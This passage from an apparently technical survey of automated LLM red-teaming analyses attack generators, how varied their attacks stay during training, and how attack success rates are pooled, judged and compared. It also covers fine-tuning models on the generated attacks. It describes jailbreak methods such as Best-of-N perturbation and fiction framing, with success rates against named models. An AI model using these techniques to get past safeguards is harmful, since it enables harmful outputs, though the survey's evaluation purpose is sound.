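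A GFlowNet samples in proportion to whatever reward its designers define, so they can give it the same target. The reward that Lee and colleagues chose is the judge's factor multiplied by π₀(x)^(1/γ). With γ = 1, this is π\* exactly, again with a logarithmic reward. Larger values of γ correspond to reinforcement learning with an entropy bonus. If the bonus has weight λ, the ideal attacker becomes

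π\*(x) ∝ π₀(x)^(β/(β+λ)) · exp( r(x)/(β+λ) )

where ∝ means "in proportion to". The bonus flattens the starting distribution as well as weakening the effect of the reward. This matters for rare attacks. A KL penalty alone keeps equally successful attacks in their starting ratio, as GX-Chen and colleagues showed and as *Weight Ensembling Improves Reasoning in Language Models* (2025) also proves for a simple reinforcement-learning method. With an entropy bonus of equal weight (λ = β), a ratio of a thousand to one falls to its square root, or about 32 to 1. A tester who drew 100 samples would then probably see the rarer attack a few times.

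The novelty terms that Hong and colleagues use are harder to describe with a fixed target distribution. The reward for a prompt falls as similar prompts accumulate, so the target keeps changing.

### Why grids and agents do not fit

Rainbow Teaming has no β. It searches each cell of its archive separately for the most successful attack, and within a cell it optimizes only for success, as training with β = 0 does. The variety comes from the number of cells. An attack type that succeeds 5 per cent of the time gets one place in the archive, the same as a type that succeeds 90 per cent of the time, whereas in the formula their shares would depend on their rewards.

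ARMs never adjusts its agent's weights, and no part of the system steers GPT-4o's choices towards a stated optimum. TreeTeaming and RISE have explicit rules for choosing which strategy to develop, and the fitter a strategy is, the more RISE's rule favours it. But these rules only select the strategy that a language model rewrites, and the new attacks depend on what that model writes. MAMJ falls between the two groups because it uses a KL penalty when training weights but not when searching for instructions.

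Researchers can write down the ideal distribution for a trained attacker and check how far training fell short of it. They have no such standard for a grid or an agent, so they can judge its variety only by looking at the attacks.

### Why the same ideal gives different attacks

Attackers trained toward the same target distribution π\* can still produce very different attacks, partly because of the direction of the KL divergence used in training. KL(π ‖ π\*) averages over the attacks that the attacker generates, so it penalises bad attacks heavily but only lightly penalises failing to generate good ones.

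For example, suppose the ideal attacker divides its attempts equally between two families of attack and writes a dud only once in a million attempts. One real attacker uses only the first family. Another uses both equally but wastes a tenth of its attempts on duds. The divergence KL(π ‖ π\*) is 0.69 for the narrow attacker and 1.06 for the broad one, so minimising it favours the narrow attacker. In the other direction, KL(π\* ‖ π), the divergence is infinite for the narrow attacker and about 0.11 for the broad one. But *Beyond Mode Collapse* (2026), which studies reasoning models, notes that using this direction requires samples from the ideal distribution, and producing those is the original problem. It adds that FlowRL, a method based on GFlowNets, also minimises KL(π ‖ π\*) and remains prone to collapse. Training partly on stored attacks, as Lee and colleagues do, can help because the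 attacker still trains on examples of a rare family after it has stopped writing them.

The training loss also affects diversity. Kwon and colleagues prove that their pairwise loss has the same ideal solution as the ordinary GFlowNet loss. With the same gibberish filter, attackers trained with the two losses succeeded at similar rates, 82.9 per cent for the pairwise loss and 85.8 per cent for the ordinary one, but the pairwise attacker's successes fell into about 60 per cent more groups. Only the ordinary loss needs an estimate of Z, and a bad estimate can push an attacker towards a few high-reward prompts.

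Lee and colleagues trained GFlowNets with eleven values of β between 0.01 and 1, and depending on the value, the attackers lost much of either their diversity or their success. Adding a second stage made the result far less sensitive to β, but because that stage weights all saved prompts equally, its target is no longer π\*.

### What happened when only success counted

Tava (2026), in *Attacker Diversity Reduction in Adaptive LLM Red Teaming*, tracked how varied the attacks from a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model were during training. Before each update, the model wrote 16 attacks on each of 96 harmful behaviours, and the reward for each attack depended only on whether a classifier labelled it a success. Training used GRPO with a KL weight (β) of 0.005. After every two attacker updates, Tava also trained the target, Microsoft's Phi-4-mini, to refuse attacks that had succeeded.

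To measure variety, Tava had the attacker write eight attacks on each of 26 other behaviours and calculated the average embedding distance between attacks on the same behaviour. The retained spread is the sum of these averages divided by the same sum for the untrained attacker. A value of 1 means training has not changed the spread.

After 24 updates in each of three runs, the retained spread was 0.63, 0.61 and 0.63. The share of behaviours on which the attacker's first attempt succeeded rose from 4, 0 and 0 per cent to 85, 58 and 77 per cent. In the first two runs, the spread rose before falling, reaching 1.41 after one update in the first and 1.66 after two in the second, so a tester who stopped then would have concluded that training made the attacks more varied.

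The later fall is partly due to longer attacks, which tend to have more similar embeddings. By the end, the average attack was between 1.2 and 2.1 times its original length. When Tava compared only attacks of similar length, the retained spread was 0.71, 0.68 and 0.72.

Runs with nearly equal scores also behaved differently. At the last update, 79 per cent of the first run's successful attacks presented the request as fiction or a hypothetical. In the third run, that approach accounted for only 32 per cent, and three others for between 17 and 30 per cent each. Both runs had a retained spread of 0.63, although a developer would learn about more kinds of attack from the third. The strategy labels are approximate because they came from an automatic comparison with seven short descriptions.

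### Tracing the narrowing to the reward

Tava's follow-up, *Tracing Attacker Diversity Reduction in Adaptive LLM Red Teaming*, repeats the experiment under three conditions to look for the cause. In the first, the target trained alongside the attacker, as before; in the second, it stayed frozen; and in the third, it trained but the attacker's learning rate was halved. The success rates in the table are shares of all attempts against the untrained target.

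| Condition | Spread, update 12 | Success, update 12 | Spread, update 24 | Success, update 24 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Target trained too | 0.891 | 50.0% | 0.552 | 83.7% |
| Target frozen | 0.496 | 61.1% | 0.519 | 67.3% |
| Target trained, attacker at half rate | 0.995 | 16.3% | 0.705 | 53.4% |

A changing target therefore delayed the narrowing but did not prevent it. The half-rate attacker kept more of its spread largely because it had learned less. At success rates of 40 to 50 per cent, the half-rate attacker's average spread was 0.75, compared with 0.93 for the full-rate attacker with a changing target.

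The reward is the best remaining explanation. In all 72 updates of the original three runs, the successful attacks were closer together than the full set they came from. New attacks also succeeded 10 to 15 percentage points more often when the most similar attack from the previous round had succeeded. Rewarding only success makes attacks that resemble earlier successes more common, so the next round starts from a narrower set.

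In the last four updates with a changing target, 83 to 88 per cent of the attacks opened with the same four words. Over the last six updates, attacks with the most common opening succeeded 62 per cent of the time and the others 52 per cent. The attacker had nearly stopped writing the others, even though they still worked about half the time. This is expected under the common objective when β is tiny and some attacks work slightly better than others.

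The attackers may have narrowed more than their objective required. If every attack either works or fails, the ideal attacker at a small β produces the untrained attacker's successful attacks in their original proportions, so its spread would match theirs. In the first three updates of the original runs, successful attacks had 73 to 87 per cent of the spread of all attacks on the same behaviours, while the trained attackers finished with about 62 per cent of their original spread. The comparison is rough, because the early figures come from different behaviours and few successes, but it suggests that both imperfect training and the objective contributed to the narrowing.

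A score based on wording would not have detected this. The average overlap in three-word sequences hardly changed during training, because attacks on the same behaviour shared few such sequences from the start. Self-BLEU could fail in the same way.

The causal claim is still tentative. Tava never changed the reward to see whether the narrowing stopped, and did not measure whether each update made particular successful attacks more likely. The follow-up has only one run per condition. Two of its runs had identical settings until the third update, but their spreads differed by 0.16 after the second. The frozen-target run also made two unusually large early updates, which may have made it narrow sooner. In the original study, Tava looked at intermediate results before deciding when to stop, which can make the final figures look more certain than they are.

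Both studies cover text attacks between fairly small models, with 26 test behaviours, one classifier and one embedding model. MAMJ trains its attacker with the same basic method, so its attacks could plausibly narrow in a similar way. However, its judge gives graded scores and its attacks include images, and nobody has repeated Tava's measurements on such a system.

### Paying the attacker to vary

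Tava set out to reproduce a finding from *Learning to Attack and Defend* (Bullwinkel, Kim and colleagues, 2026). The paper's best GRPO attacker, which could hold conversations of up to five turns, succeeded on 90 to 91 per cent of goals against GPT-4.1, but training tended to reduce its attacks to a few ways of framing a request. Bullwinkel and colleagues tried two remedies that keep the attacker's word choices random. An adaptive entropy bonus increased diversity slightly but was difficult to tune. The other method kept word-level randomness stable but did not change the dominant strategy. Because an attacker can phrase the same strategy in many ways, they propose rewarding new strategies instead, or giving the attacker different sets of instructions during training.

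Padmakumar, Derczynski and colleagues (2026), in *Training a General Purpose Automated Red Teaming Model*, tested an extra reward for variety at the level of whole attacks. They used GRPO to train Qwen3-8B as an attacker that pursues goals described in ordinary language, such as producing malicious code. They tested it on familiar goals and on goals it had not seen in training. The extra reward was higher for attacks whose embeddings differed from those of a reference set written by the untrained model.

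In one configuration, the diversity reward slightly reduced success on familiar goals, raised it on unfamiliar ones, and made the successful attacks more varied than even the untrained model's. Testers would want this pattern, since an attacker less specialised in its training goals should cope better with new ones. But when Padmakumar and colleagues added the same reward to the configuration that had previously worked best, training collapsed and the attacker rarely succeeded even on familiar goals. The configurations differed in target, judge and length of training, and each result comes from a single run. Better tuning might prevent the collapse, because they gave the two rewards equal weight and lacked the computing power to try other balances.

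The diversity reward compares each new attack with the old reference set, not with the attacker's other new attacks, so an attacker could still earn it with attacks that all differ from the reference set in the same way. The successful configuration did not do this, as its attacks were also farther from one another. Yet when Padmakumar and colleagues read the attacks, they could not identify any new features that the diversity reward had added.

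Among the attackers trained without the diversity reward, the more successful ones also tended to produce more varied successful attacks. The instructions for each attack named a specific example of the goal and a way of disguising it, both drawn from lists that a larger model had written. Much of the variety came from these instructions, as it did from the varied goals in Beutel and colleagues' work, so training had less opportunity to remove it.

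### Why average distance is not coverage

Two sets of attacks can have the same average distance between pairs and cover very different numbers of weaknesses.

Suppose a generator writes five copies each of two very different attacks. These ten attacks form 45 pairs, of which 20 are pairs of copies with a distance of 0 and 25 have a distance of 1. The average pairwise distance is 25/45, or about 0.56. A second generator writes ten different attacks, each at a distance of 0.56 from every other, so its average is the same. If each distinct attack exploits a different weakness, the first generator has found two weaknesses and the second has found ten.

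*Learning Intractable Multimodal Policies with Reparameterization and Diversity Regularization* (2025) makes the same point about reinforcement learning in general. Average pairwise distance can overstate diversity when the data form tiny clusters far apart, and rewarding it can even encourage such clusters. In the example, the generator loses no reward by moving from ten evenly spaced attacks to two distant groups.

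The distance from each attack to its nearest neighbour would show the difference, since it is 0 in the first set and 0.56 in the second. Counting groups of similar attacks would also show it. Kwon and colleagues found that Rainbow Teaming covered 33 groups with a success rate of 66 per cent. That was nearly twice as many groups as the ordinary GFlowNet, which succeeded far more often. The count depends on how similar two attacks must be to share a group, and a group of similar prompts is not the same as a weakness in the target.

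### Estimating what a generator has not yet shown

A tester who has sorted attacks into types can estimate how much more the generator has to show. The method comes from Alan Turing and I. J. Good, who worked together as wartime codebreakers, and Good published it in 1953. If N samples include n₁ types that appear exactly once, the estimated chance that the next sample will be of a new type is

n₁ / N

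If we set aside one of the N samples, its type is missing from the rest only if that type occurred once. Doing this for every sample in turn gives n₁ missing types in N trials, so n₁/N is a fair guide to the chance that the next draw will be of a new type.

For example, a tester draws 200 successful attacks on the crossword assistant and sorts them into 12 types, of which 4 appear once. The estimated share of the generator's successes that belong to types not yet found is 4/200, or 2 per cent. That 2 per cent could be one uncommon type or hundreds of very rare ones, so the estimate doesn't show that the tester has found 98 per cent of the types. It is also imprecise, because only four types appeared once.

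Three of the attackers Kwon and colleagues tested show what we can learn from the estimate. The number of groups that appear once cannot exceed the total number of groups, so the published averages put an upper limit on it even without the full counts. Jailbreak-R1 is a larger attacker that its developers had trained on other models.

| Attacker | Successes in 1,024 attempts | Groups | Chance that the next success is in a new group |
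|---|---|---|---|
| Plain reinforcement learning | about 939 | 3 | at most 0.3% |
| Kwon and colleagues' GFlowNet | about 948 | 134 | at most 14% |
| Jailbreak-R1 | about 75 | 75 | about 100% |

Each of Jailbreak-R1's successes was in a group of its own, so more attempts would almost certainly have added groups. Its total of 75 mainly reflects how rarely it succeeded. For plain reinforcement learning, the estimate is close to zero, which means that attacker had found nearly all the groups it was likely to find. A tester could easily conclude that the whole search was nearly complete, but another attacker found 134 groups on the same target.

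The estimate applies only to the generator's own attacks, because every sample comes from that generator's distribution. A weakness that the generator never reaches does not appear in the counts, however common it would be in attacks from people or another system. As a result, the generator that has collapsed onto the narrowest range of attacks gets the most reassuring estimate.

The calculation also assumes that the samples are drawn independently from a fixed distribution. A frozen attacker, such as a trained GFlowNet or VERA-V, meets this condition. ARMs does not, because each attack can change the memory that shapes the next. A finished Rainbow Teaming archive does not meet it either, because it keeps one attack per cell. If the tester treated each cell as a type, every type would appear exactly once, so the estimate would always be 100 per cent.

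To find weaknesses that one generator can't reach, a tester needs attacks from a different source. If a second generator succeeds with many types of attack that the first never produced, the first has missed a lot. Even if the second adds no new types, both may be missing the same weaknesses, especially if they were built from similar language models or trained using the same judge.

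## What an attack success rate from a generator does and does not show

Researchers use attack success rates (ASRs) to rank attacks and to argue that one model is safer than another. Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026) argue in *Comparison requires valid measurement* that ASRs often can't support either conclusion. They compare an ASR to the survival rate in a drug trial. If 65 per cent of patients survive on a new drug and 40 per cent on an old one, doctors treat both rates as estimates of what would happen to other patients. They would reject the comparison if one rate covered two years and the other three. Chouldechova and colleagues find similar mismatches in well-known jailbreak studies.

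### What the rate estimates

Four choices fix the quantity that an ASR estimates. They are the range of attack goals, the conditions (such as the attacker's access and the target's settings), the criterion for a harmful response, and the rule for pooling several attempts at a goal into one result. If each goal gets one attempt, the quantity is

α = P[ s(L(g)) = 1 ]

where g is a goal drawn at random from the chosen range, L(g) is the target's response, and s is 1 if the response really meets the criterion and 0 if it doesn't. If each goal gets K attempts and one success is enough, the quantity becomes

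α_K = P[ at least one of the K responses has s = 1 ]

Chouldechova and colleagues argue that attack success rates can be compared only if the underlying quantities are worth comparing and each experiment measures its own quantity accurately.

The pooling rule alone can greatly change the attack success rate. Suppose a tester tries two attack templates on five goals. Template A works on goals 1, 2 and 3, and template B works on goals 3 and 4.

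| Pooling rule | Successes | ASR |
|---|---|---|
| Every attempt counts separately | 5 of 10 | 50% |
| Only the better template counts | 3 of 5 | 60% |
| One success per goal is enough | 4 of 5 | 80% |
| Every attempt at the goal must succeed | 1 of 5 | 20% |

Some papers use the label "Top-1" for the better-template rule and others for the one-success rule. *The Great Pretender* (2026) uses the strictest rule, because it studies how reliably an attack works when repeated. Under that rule, more attempts lower the ASR.

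### How repeated attempts add up

If each attempt at a goal has an independent 5 per cent chance of success, the chance of at least one success in 30 attempts is 1 − 0.95³⁰, or about 79 per cent. A paper could truthfully report either 5 or 79 per cent for the same attack on the same model.

Real goals vary in difficulty, which lowers the share of goals achieved after repeated attempts. If half the goals have a 10 per cent chance per attempt and the other half have none, the average chance is 5 per cent, but 30 attempts at each goal succeed on only 48 per cent of goals. *Escaping Alignment* (Biroli, 2026) measured how much this chance varies by adding random noise to several small models' internal representations of harmful prompts. Its fitted figures for Llama 3.1 8B imply a success rate of about 6 per cent on a prompt of average difficulty, 42 per cent on one a standard deviation easier,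 and 1 per cent on one a standard deviation harder.

Giving one attack many attempts per goal and another only one undermines a comparison of their success rates, as in a case that Chouldechova and colleagues re-examined. Huang and colleagues reported in 2023 that their attack on Llama 2 13B Chat succeeded on 89 per cent of goals, while GCG, an older method that appends an optimised string of characters to the request, succeeded on 31 per cent. Huang and colleagues' attack leaves the request unchanged and varies the settings that control how the target picks its words. It generated eight responses under each of 49 settings, 392 in all, and a scoring model chose the most promising one for the judge. GCG got a single response per goal. If each response had a 1 per cent chance of success, at least one of 392 would succeed 98 per cent of the time.

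Chouldechova and colleagues repeated the experiment with 49 responses per goal under each setting. The average success rate of a single response stayed at about 20 per cent except at the highest temperatures, where word choice is most random. The share of goals with at least one success in 49 rose much more as the temperature increased.

A simple case shows how that can happen. If an attack always succeeds on a fifth of the goals and never on the rest, its success rate is 20 per cent whether it gets one response per goal or 49. If it instead has a 20 per cent chance on every goal, the rate for one response is the same, but at least one of 49 responses will succeed on almost every goal. Higher temperatures moved Llama 2 towards the second case by giving many goals a small chance of success where there had been almost none. The re-examination doesn't show that GCG is the better attack. A fairer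 test would have tried 392 of the 500 strings that GCG produces on the way to its final one.

### Baselines that need no clever attack

If many attempts alone can produce a high ASR, a new generator should have to outperform repeating the original request. Chouldechova and colleagues took 160 requests from an earlier comparison of 17 jailbreak methods and sent each one, unmodified, to Llama 2 7B Chat 50 times. For 83 per cent of the requests, at least one response counted as harmful. The best jailbreak in the earlier comparison had scored 88 per cent with about the same number of attempts, and most of the others had scored below 60 per cent.

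The 83 per cent figure is a weak measure of how unsafe Llama 2 is. Chouldechova and colleagues used a different judge from the earlier study and a temperature of 2.0, twice the highest setting in Huang and colleagues' original experiments. They also criticise the requests, such as one for tips on using adult dating apps. Of the ten requests about political activities, they found that one would clearly break OpenAI's policy if the model complied, two clearly would not, and seven were borderline. Complying with a harmless request is not a failure, even if the judge counts it as one. The result does show that a high pooled ASR is poor evidence that an attack is sophisticated.

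*Best-of-N Jailbreaking* (Hughes, Price and colleagues, 2024) describes a stronger baseline that also works with images and sound. The attack makes small random changes to a request and resubmits it until the target complies or the attempts run out. For text, the changes affect spelling and capital letters. For images, a program draws the request as text in random fonts, colours and positions. For audio, the attack varies properties such as speed, pitch and background noise. It doesn't learn from the target's responses. The table gives the share of 159 HarmBench requests on which at least one attempt succeeded.

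| Input | Attempts per request | GPT-4o | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Gemini 1.5 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Text | up to 10,000 | 89% | 78% | 50% |
| Images | up to 7,200 | 56% | 33% | 25% |
| Audio | up to 7,200 | 71% (Realtime version) | – | 59% |

A single unmodified text request succeeded on 0.6 per cent of goals against Claude 3.5 Sonnet, while trying 100 altered versions succeeded on 41 per cent. With 500 attempts, Best-of-N's random changes to the text had 3.5 to 22 times the success rate of resampling the original request at a temperature of 1. Plain resampling is so much weaker a baseline on these models than the Llama 2 result suggests that developers should also compare their generators with Best-of-N.

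Hughes and colleagues found that Best-of-N was less effective with images than with text on every model they tested with both. This is consistent with evidence that some disguises work better as pictures, because the image version of Best-of-N only varies how the written request looks. An attack success rate for "image attacks" therefore means little without a description of the attack.

A generator can also be valuable without a higher final ASR. If it succeeds within 20 attempts while random changes need thousands, it is a greater threat, because a company can more easily notice and block someone who sends thousands of similar requests. This advantage is visible in a curve of success against attempts, but not in a single rate measured at the end of the budget.

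Testers would like to predict that curve without paying for every attempt. Hughes and colleagues fitted the formula

−log(ASR) = a · N^(−b)

to the first 1,000 attempts and used it to predict the ASR at the full budget, with an average error of 4.6 percentage points. Biroli disputes the formula. On his account, b changes slowly as N grows, because the easy goals fall early and further progress depends on the hardest ones. *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling* (2026) takes a third approach, which estimates the spread of success rates across goals from a few attempts at each and calculates the pooled ASR from that. All these predictions are least certain for goals on which the small sample contains no successes, and those goals matter most at large budgets.

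### When the judge is wrong

A judge makes two kinds of mistake. It can miss a harmful response or wrongly flag a safe one. Let TPR, the true positive rate, be the share of harmful responses that it flags, and FPR, the false positive rate, the share of safe responses that it flags. With one attempt per goal, the average measured ASR is

TPR · α + FPR · (1 − α)

Chouldechova and colleagues give an example in which two systems each fail on half the goals and the judge is right 80 per cent of the time on each. The measured attack success rate is 46 per cent for the first system and 60 per cent for the second. The judge's error rates on each system can be calculated from these figures.

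| | Harmful responses flagged | Safe responses flagged | Measured ASR |
|---|---|---|---|
| First system | 76% | 16% | 0.5 × 0.76 + 0.5 × 0.16 = 46% |
| Second system | 90% | 30% | 0.5 × 0.90 + 0.5 × 0.30 = 60% |

The judge is stricter with the second system, and its overall accuracy does not reveal this. A tester who knows both error rates can correct the result:

α = (measured ASR − FPR) / (TPR − FPR)

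For the second system, this gives (0.60 − 0.30) / 0.60, or 50 per cent. The correction requires people to label a sample of responses from each target, because error rates measured on one target may not hold for another.

In practice, judges make more errors on some models than on others. In a study of simple adaptive attacks by Andriushchenko and colleagues, a rule-based judge gave attack success rates of 24 per cent for Claude 3 Haiku and 40 per cent for Claude 3.5 Sonnet, while a ChatGPT judge gave 64 and 36 per cent, reversing the order of the two models. Errors can also vary by attack. For example, an attack that confuses the target may produce nonsense, which some common judges flag as harmful.

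Repeated attempts greatly increase the effect of a judge's false alarms on the ASR. Suppose a target never produces a harmful response, but the judge wrongly flags 2 per cent of its responses. If the errors are independent, a test with 30 attempts per goal reports an ASR of 1 − 0.98³⁰, or about 45 per cent. A target that produces harmful responses on 1 per cent of attempts would score only 26 per cent with a perfect judge, so the safer model would look much worse.

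If the independence assumption is wrong, the pooled figure could be either lower or higher. A judge may misclassify responses only on certain goals, which would concentrate the false alarms there and lower the figure. But many generators use the judge's score as feedback, so they may steer towards responses that it misclassifies, which would raise the figure. RISE ran into this problem and rewrote its judge's instructions during trial runs.

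Hughes and colleagues had people review every response their classifier flagged. This removes false alarms from the count, but it can make the ASR too low. The attack stops at the first flagged response, so if a reviewer overturns the flag, the goal counts as a failure even though a later attempt might have worked. Hughes and colleagues attribute the apparent plateau in their results for Claude 3 Opus and Llama 3 to this effect.

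### The scores behind ARMs' results

ARMs uses "attack success rate" (ASR) for two different measures. On the three public benchmarks it is the average judge score, while on the three sets based on regulations it is the share of cases that get the top score, 5 out of 5. If every response scored three quarters of the way up the scale, the ASR would be 75 per cent by the first measure and zero by the second.

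When Chen and colleagues had GPT-4o judge Claude 3.7's responses on the EU AI Act set, it gave 76.9 per cent of them the top score and 93.9 per cent a score of at least 4. Lowering the success threshold from the top score to 4 would therefore have raised the ASR by 17 percentage points. ARMs had a lower ASR against Claude 3.7 on the EU set than on StrongReject, but this is not evidence that the model handles the EU risks better.

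The attempt budget also affects how models rank. On the public benchmark JailbreakV, GPT-4o looked the safest of three models after two turns, with an ASR of 14 per cent compared with 21 for Claude 3.7 and 23 for Claude 3.5. After 30 turns it looked the least safe, with about 82 per cent compared with 72 for each of the others.

Changing the judge also had a large effect on one result. With GPT-4o as both target and agent, ARMs scored 76.9 per cent on the EU set when GPT-4o was the judge and 100 per cent when the judge was o3-mini, a reasoning model. On StrongReject, the same change lowered the score slightly, from 93.1 to 90.4 per cent.

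The jump to 100 per cent may not come from scoring alone, because the judge in ARMs also gives the agent feedback and decides when an attack has succeeded. Chen and colleagues think o3-mini guides the attack better than GPT-4o. The two judges gave the top score to similar shares of Claude 3.7's responses on the EU set (76.9 and 78.5 per cent), which supports this view, but they gave the same score to only 78 per cent of individual responses. An agent with up to 30 turns per goal has many chances to find a response that its judge overrates. Rescoring the responses from the o3-mini run with GPT-4o and human reviewers would help to separate better attacks from more generous scoring.

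Chen and colleagues compared both judges, GPT-4o and o3-mini, with human reviewers on 50 random EU cases. GPT-4o gave exactly the same score as the reviewers 82 per cent of the time, and o3-mini did so 90 per cent of the time. These overall agreement rates don't show how often each judge wrongly gives the top score.

Because ARMs adapts its attacks to each target, Chen and colleagues also built a fixed benchmark of 1,020 cases so that every model faces the same inputs. They selected the cases by hand from a larger collection of successful attacks on Claude 3.5, Claude 3.7 and GPT-4o. An ASR on this benchmark can't be used to estimate how often ARMs' attacks work in general, because the selection left out the failures. The benchmark also disadvantages the three source models unequally, because GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 each supplied about 45 per cent of the larger collection and Claude 3.5 supplied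 only 10 per cent.

The comparison is fairer for models that supplied no attacks, though a low score doesn't mean a model would resist attacks that the generator adapts to it. Claude 4 Sonnet failed on 48.5 per cent of the benchmark's OWASP cases, which concern software flaws. When ARMs could adapt its attacks to that model, it succeeded on 96 per cent of its own OWASP test set. The gap is large enough to matter, even though the two sets contain different cases.

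### What a common test harness solves

*OpenRT* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) is a test harness, which is software that runs many attacks on many models under shared rules. Wang, Chen and colleagues ran 35 of its 37 attack methods on ten multimodal models and did a similar test on ten text models. All attacks used the same HarmBench goals, and DeepSeek-V3.2 wrote the text for every attack that needed a language model. GPT-4o-mini judged every response, and only a score of 5 out of 5 counted as a success. This removes several of the mismatches described above, because a difference between two attacks' success rates cannot come from different goals, a stronger writing model or a looser threshold.

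The table gives results for three of the multimodal models. The averages for text and image attacks are calculated from the published rates for each attack.

| Attack | GPT-5.2 | Claude Haiku 4.5 | Gemini 3 Pro Preview |
|---|---|---|---|
| FigStep (image) | 2.0% | 1.5% | 7.5% |
| IDEATOR (image) | 31.5% | 17.0% | 80.0% |
| MML (image) | 4.5% | 75.0% | 40.5% |
| Mousetrap (text) | 97.5% | 0.0% | 49.0% |
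| X-Teaming (text) | 75.5% | 47.5% | 86.5% |
| Average of 26 text attacks | 25.7% | 11.4% | 34.2% |
| Average of 9 image attacks | 14.9% | 19.2% | 30.8% |
| Average of all 35 | 22.9% | 13.4% | 33.3% |

Claude Haiku 4.5 has the lowest average attack success rate overall, but GPT-5.2 has the lowest on image attacks. The overall average favours Claude Haiku 4.5 partly because the collection contains nearly three times as many text attacks as image attacks. An average also depends on which attacks the researchers include, and adding a few old methods that no longer work would make every model look safer. A determined attacker would use the method that works best on the target, so the highest rate for each model may be more informative. EvoSynth, a text attack that evolves its methods as code, had the highest rate on GPT-5.2 (99 per cent) and Gemini 3 Pro Preview (100 per cent). On Claude Haiku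 4.5, it reached 74 per cent, one point below MML.

Wang and colleagues did not give each attack the same budget. Against GPT-5.2, GPTFuzzer made 9,705 calls and used 9.4 million tokens, while several simple attacks used fewer than 200,000 tokens. A ranking of attacks by ASR therefore reflects both how efficient each attack is and how many calls and tokens it used.

Using the same judge for every model doesn't guarantee equal error rates. GPT-4o-mini may misread one model's style of refusal more often than another's, and Wang and colleagues don't report its error rates by target or attack. This is why Chouldechova and colleagues argue that standardising an experiment is not enough to make its results comparable.

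A low ASR can also mislead. OpenRT records a failed attack when an attack program crashes, so a rate near zero could mean that the target resisted or that the software broke. Rainbow Teaming succeeded on 0.5 per cent of goals against GPT-5.2, and its successful prompts were virtually identical, although the method is designed to produce varied prompts, so OpenRT's version may not reproduce the original method well.

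The newest models in the test date from 2025, and Hughes et al. and Chen et al. tested older ones, so none of these rates was measured on models released in late 2026.

### Three uses of a result

A tester who claims only that a weakness exists needs one harmful response, confirmed by a person. The number of attempts and the way the generator chose its goals don't affect this proof. Chouldechova and colleagues exempt this use of red-teaming from most of their criticism because it aims to find examples rather than measure anything. The tester should still repeat the attack, because prompts that had worked once worked again only about 20 per cent of the time when Hughes and colleagues resubmitted them. A developer who tries such a prompt once after an update and gets a refusal learns almost nothing about whether the update fixed the problem.

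Comparing models requires the same goals, budget, criterion and pooling rule, and judge errors that are small or known for each model. The attacks can differ between models, as they may with an adaptive generator, and the comparison then measures what that generator achieves against each model within the budget. The number of goals limits how small a difference the test can detect. With 60 goals and an ASR of 80 per cent, the 95 per cent margin of error is about 10 percentage points either way, before allowing for differences between runs.

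Comparing risk categories within one model is harder. If a model fails on 80 per cent of fraud goals and 40 per cent of violence goals, it may be weaker on fraud, or the fraud goals may be milder. The comparison would be meaningful if both sets reflected what users request, but benchmark developers usually write goals to fill a list of categories.

Estimating real-world risk requires the most information. If a harmful request succeeds 1 per cent of the time, someone who makes 100 independent attempts has a 63 per cent chance of succeeding at least once. To predict how often a deployed model will cause harm, a company would have to know how many people would try, how often, what they want, whether its other safeguards would stop them and how much the responses would help them. Hughes and colleagues count a response as a success if it contains relevant information, even if it is incomplete.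 They also switched off Gemini's optional safety filter, because an attacker could do the same. Both decisions suit a search for weaknesses, but they make the ASR a poor forecast of actual harm.

### When a generator finds nothing

Suppose a generator draws 300 independent attacks and none succeeds. If the true success rate were 1 per cent, the chance of this would be 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 4.9 per cent. The tester can therefore say with 95 per cent confidence that the rate is below about 1 per cent. The 95 per cent upper limit after N attempts without a success is roughly 3/N.

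That limit applies only to this generator, with these goals and settings. If the generator has collapsed onto one kind of attack, the 300 attempts show only that this kind rarely works. The limit also holds only if the judge never misses a success. If the judge catches only 80 per cent of harmful responses, the limit rises to about 1.25 per cent.

A success rate below 1 per cent can still be dangerous. If one goal has a 0.5 per cent chance of success per attempt, 300 attempts at it will all fail about 22 per cent of the time, but an attacker who makes 1,000 attempts will almost certainly succeed at least once. If the 300 attempts cover 300 different goals, the 1 per cent limit applies to the average success rate across those goals. A few goals could have a much higher rate even though the only attempt at each one failed.

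### What a report should disclose

Chouldechova and colleagues recommend that researchers define what they are measuring, check that their test requests are really harmful, and report the judge's performance separately for each target and attack. The cases above suggest a longer list. A report of an ASR should disclose:

- The attack goals, including their number and source, and whether the generator trained on similar ones.
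- The exact version of the target, its system prompt and temperature, and which filters were active.
- The attacker's access to the target and its full budget for each goal, counting discarded candidates, refinements and repeated responses.
- The pooling rule, with the result of every attempt so that readers can apply a different rule.
- The judge's model, instructions and threshold, and whether its scores also guided the generator or decided when to stop.
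- The judge's rates of missed successes and false alarms for each target and attack, based on responses that people have labelled.
- For a fixed benchmark, how its developers selected the cases and which models the attacks came from.
- The results of plain resampling and Best-of-N with the same number of attempts.
- The number of crashed runs, and the margin of error across goals and repeated runs.

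## Tuning models on generated attacks

Developers can use successful attacks as training data. They run a generator, keep the attacks that worked, and replace each harmful response with a refusal or a safe answer. They then add ordinary requests with helpful answers, fine-tune the model on the whole set, and attack it again.

Fine-tuning of this kind teaches by imitation. If y is the desired response to an input x, training adjusts the model's weights θ to minimise

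L(θ) = −E[ log p_θ(y | x) ]

where E is the average over the training set. A refusal to which the model gives a probability of 0.01 contributes 4.6 to this average, and one with a probability of 0.9 contributes 0.1. As Yousaf, Chakraborty and colleagues (2026), in *Safe in Its Own Words*, point out, minimising L is equivalent to minimising the KL divergence between the source of the responses and the model. The model therefore picks up the source's threshold for refusing along with the wording of its refusals.

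The source of the refusals used for tuning differs between studies. Samvelyan and colleagues had Llama 2 70B Chat write them under special instructions, while Lee and colleagues prompted the target model to refuse and then trained it on those refusals. Chen and colleagues used other VLMs, whose refusals explain which rule the request breaks.

### Why variety should help

Suppose the puzzle magazine tunes its crossword assistant on a thousand copies of the spelling attack. The assistant can reach a low loss by refusing every question about spelling. It would still give away 7 across to someone who asked for a rhyme, and it would refuse a reader who only wanted to know how to spell "rhythm". If the thousand attacks use fifty different disguises, refusing one topic or phrase no longer covers them all. They all ask for an answer from the grid, which is the request the magazine wants the assistant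 to refuse.

A model trained only on attacks could learn to refuse everything, so the training set also needs ordinary requests. These help most when they resemble the attacks. If the attacks involve spelling, for example, adding questions about the weather would not stop the model from refusing harmless questions about spelling.

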